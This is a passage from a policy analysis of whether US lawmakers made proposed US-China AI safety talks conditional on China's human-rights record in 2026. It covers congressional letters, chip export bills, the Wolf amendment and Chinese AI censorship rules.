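Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, also concentrated on enforcement. He announced a hearing for 23 September on a possible AI safety agreement and called for "basic inspections and safety standards", according to IANS's *US lawmakers urge Trump to press China on detained Americans, AI chips* (2026). Afterwards he wrote to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI to ask about self-improving AI, plans for superintelligence, emergency "kill switches", model testing and international verification, IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026) reported. The reported questions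 did not cover censorship or surveillance, although Chinese law requires these companies to censor their models.

The most detailed Republican position comes from Jim Banks of Indiana, who wrote to five senior officials on 13 May, during the week of the Beijing summit. *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) includes the full letter. Banks took the dangers of AI seriously, including the risk of losing control of powerful systems, and thought AI belonged on the summit agenda. But he rejected an agreement modeled on arms control, arguing that China has a record of breaking its commitments and that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons.

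He proposed a test for choosing topics for the talks. If the United States would adopt an AI policy for its own security even knowing that China might cheat, officials should raise that policy with China and ask China to do the same. He did not mention human rights.

A policy that passes this test leaves the United States almost nothing to make conditional on human rights. Suppose the United States would require its AI companies to report stolen models whatever China did. It could not credibly threaten to drop that rule unless China freed prisoners, because the rule protects Americans. It could withhold only the talks with China. So a senator who follows Banks's reasoning has little use for a human-rights condition, however strongly he opposes repression.

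### The limits members did set: chips

Members of both parties put limits on what the talks could include, mostly concerning advanced chips. Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee wrote in May that "AI safety talks cannot serve as a Trojan Horse for technological surrender". Before the September summit, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said that blocking China's access to the best American AI technology should be "non-negotiable".

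They had matching bills, and Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes two that senators had agreed to include in a package of amendments to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. One, sponsored by Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, would require location tracking on advanced chips; a House committee had approved a similar bill 42 to 0. The other, led by Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, would press allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The Chinese government complained that such measures would disrupt global supply chains.

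Unlike a rights condition, these limits restrict what the United States may offer and require nothing of China. They would still affect any attempt at linkage, because chips are an obvious thing to offer Beijing in exchange for a concession on prisoners, and Congress was trying to rule out that offer. Chips may also be a weaker incentive than they appear. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced American AI chips it can buy under licence, while it builds up its own supply.

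A bipartisan resolution from early May, backed by sixteen senators including Banks, had a similar emphasis. It listed security, economic, technological, diplomatic and strategic threats from China, according to *Senator Coons leads bipartisan group of senators highlighting Chinese threat* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026).

### Human-rights appeals in the same weeks

Members of Congress still raised repression in China. In the week of the September summit, ten senators wrote to Trump asking him to press Xi to release detained pastors and members of religious minorities, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026). Republicans Chuck Grassley and Ted Budd led the letter with Democrat Tim Kaine. Jeff Merkley tried to pass a resolution condemning China's intimidation of critics abroad, but Republican senators blocked it while Xi was in the United States.

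Democrats had also led a hearing on human rights in China on 15 September, and House members wrote about the country's "ethnic unity" law, which critics see as a tool for assimilating minorities. Another statement, on political prisoners, followed in November.

These appeals did not make AI cooperation conditional on human rights. The ten senators asked Trump to raise the prisoners with Xi, much as Ronald Reagan raised refuseniks at missile summits, but did not ask him to withhold AI cooperation until China released them. The May statement welcomed the AI talks in one paragraph and criticised Trump in another for failing to free Jimmy Lai, a jailed Hong Kong publisher, and Ezra Jin, a pastor, but it did not connect the two subjects.

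Several members took part in both efforts.

| Member | On AI talks | On human rights in China |
|---|---|---|
| James McGovern, House Democrat | Signed the 18 September letter | Sponsored the 2021 law on forced labour in Xinjiang |
| Chris Van Hollen, Senate Democrat | Led the 23 September letter | Joined the May statement on Lai and Jin |
| Tammy Duckworth, Senate Democrat | Signed the 23 September letter | Joined the May statement on Lai and Jin |
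| Tim Kaine, Senate Democrat | Welcomed the talks in May | Led the letter on detained pastors |
| Jeff Merkley, Senate Democrat | Welcomed the talks in May | Sponsored the blocked resolution; signed the letter on pastors |

Of these legislators, McGovern is the least likely to have left out human rights through indifference. He has worked on Chinese human rights for years, and Beijing sanctioned him for it in July 2024. He is probably the House member most likely to insist on a rights clause, but the four aims he signed on to don't include one.

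One human-rights case bears directly on the AI talks, though nobody seems to have made the connection publicly. On 17 September, Budd and Edward Markey introduced a resolution, with a companion in the House, about American academics detained in China. One, Youlin Chen, did earthquake research with Chinese colleagues. By the sponsors' account, China has held him without trial since November 2024 and denied him a lawyer for the first 434 days. The other, Min Zin, runs a think tank on Myanmar. Chinese authorities detained him at Kunming airport in June 2026, after he accepted an invitation to a university event.

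The resolution asks the State Department to advise Americans to reconsider travel to China. A day later, the House Democrats asked for more dialogue between the two countries' AI researchers, some of whom would presumably have to make that trip. A promise by both governments not to detain visiting scientists would be a narrow rights condition that would clearly help the talks. Like the protection for engineers who talk to inspectors, it would make a safety agreement work better, and Beijing could grant it much more easily than it could release its critics.

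### The laws and bills nearest to linkage

The Wolf amendment is the spending ban on the White House science office and NASA described in the opening section. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican and longtime critic of China's treatment of religious believers, got the first version into law in 2011. The amendment's human-rights check on Chinese officials the science office meets is the closest thing to an existing rights condition on AI talks.

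However, the amendment does not cover the State Department or the Treasury, whose secretary has been the main public voice on the talks. Of the five officials Banks wrote to in May, only Michael Kratsios, the science office's director, runs an agency that the amendment names. Trump can avoid the rights check by leaving Kratsios's office out of the meetings. Congress must also renew the ban every year, although it has done so since 2011 and its temporary funding laws normally carry such terms forward.

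An early dispute raises doubt about whether Congress can restrict diplomacy this way at all. In May 2011 the science office took part in talks with Chinese officials on innovation policy, despite the new ban. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded that the science office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the talks. Justice Department lawyers disagreed, holding that Congress could not use a spending ban to stop the president from conducting diplomacy through the officials he chooses.

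No court settled the question. If a future Congress made AI talks depend on the release of prisoners, a president could make the same argument and continue the talks. The argument would be much weaker against a condition on what the talks produce, such as money for joint testing.

Congress considered a related question again in 2024, when the decades-old science and technology agreement with China was up for renewal. A House committee voted 50 to 0 for a bill that would have required the secretary of state to send Congress the text of any new agreement of this kind in advance, with an explanation of how the department would address human-rights concerns. The secretary could have met this requirement without China changing anything.

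The bill did not become law before that Congress ended in January 2025. In December 2024, the Biden administration had renewed the agreement for five years and limited it to basic research. The State Department said that the new text did not support work on critical and emerging technologies, which include AI, and that it had new protections for researchers' safety. So the administration had already negotiated something like the narrow clause suggested above, a few weeks after China arrested Chen. His continued detention is a reason to doubt that general protections are enough, though he was arrested before the renewal and the agreement may not cover him.

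A third measure, H.R.5022, would add a review of human-rights abuse to decisions on exporting AI chips. The executive has used export controls in response to such abuse before. In October 2019 the Commerce Department restricted sales to 28 Chinese organisations, including the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii, over the repression in Xinjiang. Chips suit a rights condition better than safety talks do because China wants them, withholding them doesn't harm American security, and they can run the surveillance that the condition is meant to discourage.

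No known bill makes the AI safety talks themselves depend on how China treats its people.

### Whether safety talks can leave repression out

The Human Rights Foundation, a New York group that campaigns against dictatorships, warned in July 2026 that agreeing on AI guardrails must not mean ignoring repression. A supporter of that view can point out that AI is already part of the repression in Xinjiang, where police have used a data system that flags people for investigation for reasons such as unusual electricity use. An agreement that treats China's government as a responsible manager of AI could make it harder to criticise such systems.

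"Safety" also has a political meaning in Chinese regulation. Rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should check that a model refuses at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, which must include questions on politically forbidden subjects. A method that reliably stops a model from explaining how to make a pathogen could also help stop it from discussing the Tiananmen killings.

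This is a fair objection to sharing testing methods, which Bessent said the November dialogue would do. The Van Hollen letter cites China's testing and registration rules and asks how consistently officials apply them, but not what the tests check for, which also matters. Still, the objection supports limiting what the two sides share more than it supports a condition about prisoners. They could compare tests for pathogens, hacking and loss of control, and leave out general techniques for making models refuse requests. Much of the knowledge about those techniques is already public, so sharing it might give Chinese censors little extra help.

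Scholars at Brookings and elsewhere have argued for narrow technical talks. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and security since 2019, well before their governments began meeting. These scholars say the two sides should start with subjects that require little trust because each side wants the other to succeed, such as keeping dangerous models away from terrorists or making sure that a malfunction does not look like an attack. A broader agenda gives officials on both sides more reasons to walk out, and the Geneva meeting, where both sides raised complaints, led to no regular series of talks.

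The weak point in this argument is that narrow talks may stay narrow. An incident channel is useful after something goes wrong, but it doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous system. If the two governments later want inspections, they will need to protect the engineers who answer questions. They can ask for that protection without raising the subject of political prisoners, but not if they exclude everything that resembles a human right.

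### Beijing's conditions and Europe's position

At the Lima meeting in November 2024, Xi told Biden that China had four "red lines" the United States must not challenge: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and its right to development. The two leaders announced their understanding on AI and nuclear weapons at the same meeting. Xi was evidently willing to reach a safety understanding with a government that criticised his human-rights record, but he had also signalled that he would regard a formal human-rights demand as crossing a red line.

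China attaches conditions of its own, usually about Taiwan. It suspended climate talks and cancelled several military meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited the island. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. In Shenzhen, Xi warned again that the United States must handle Taiwan properly to avoid serious upheaval in the relationship. Xinhua's official English account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), gives his terms for good relations as "respect, fairness and reciprocity".

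The Senate Foreign Relations Democrats who welcomed AI talks in May also told the administration to move ahead with $14 billion in arms sales to Taiwan. They have good reasons, unrelated to AI, to want those sales. But Beijing's record suggests that it is more likely to suspend an AI channel over arms for Taiwan than over letters about pastors, so leaving human rights out of the text would not protect the channel from the larger risk.

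The European Parliament has not faced the choice yet, because no AI safety agreement with China has come before it. In a September 2021 resolution on China, it proposed cooperation on global challenges and engagement on human rights as separate parts of one strategy, which is close to a parallel track. But at the time it was refusing to consider the investment agreement with China because China had sanctioned some of its members. The Parliament may be more inclined than Congress to use a vote on an AI agreement as leverage, because it would almost certainly get a vote if the agreement bound the EU.

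The Council of Europe, a separate body with 46 member states, took a different approach by making human rights the subject of an AI treaty. Its convention on AI, human rights and democracy opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States and the EU were among the first to sign. China took no part in the negotiations. Governments that already broadly agreed about rights could write such a treaty fairly quickly, but it does nothing about the risk that a Chinese laboratory loses control of a model.

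### A choice, or no vote to attach a condition to

Perhaps legislators left human rights out of their AI requests only because they had no vote to bargain with. Henry Jackson could make his demand because the Soviet trade agreement needed an act of Congress. The members who wrote to the president in 2026 had no vote he needed, most of them were in the minority, and the talks had barely begun. They may have asked for what they thought they could get and saved harder demands for an agreement that comes to a vote.

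The letters fit this explanation poorly. Members can ask for anything in a letter, and the Van Hollen group went as far as asking for a possible halt to frontier AI development. A sentence about prisoners would have been easy to add, but members with long records on human rights left it out while pressing prisoners' cases in other letters and resolutions during the same months.

Senators could also have tried to use the defence authorisation bill for a rule on AI cooperation, as they did for chip controls. Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, agreed to put Cotton's chip bill into the package, but he raised the detained pastors by signing the September letter to the president.

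This looks like a real preference for parallel tracks, at least among Democrats who want the talks to succeed. But the signers are self-selected, since members who oppose talks with Beijing have no reason to sign a letter asking for them. All 46 signers of the two September letters on AI are Democrats, while seven of the ten senators who wrote about the pastors are Republicans. A treaty would need votes from both parties. Few of the Republicans whose votes would decide the matter have said what they would require of an AI agreement. Banks has, and his main worry was cheating.

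The 2024 science bill suggests roughly what Congress might do if it voted on AI talks with China. Members of both parties unanimously included human rights in the bill, but only as a matter for the secretary of state to explain. A law on AI cooperation could easily include a similar reporting duty, because it would let members register their concern without stopping the talks.

Democrats will have more say from January, when they take control of both houses. Meeks and Khanna are the senior Democrats on two of the committees most concerned with China. At an unofficial hearing in early December on the risks of AI competition with China, Khanna called for Congress to regulate and tax AI (IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026)). Democrats will be able to include a rights condition on AI talks in a spending or defence bill in 2027, so the lack of a suitable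 vote will no longer explain why there isn't one.
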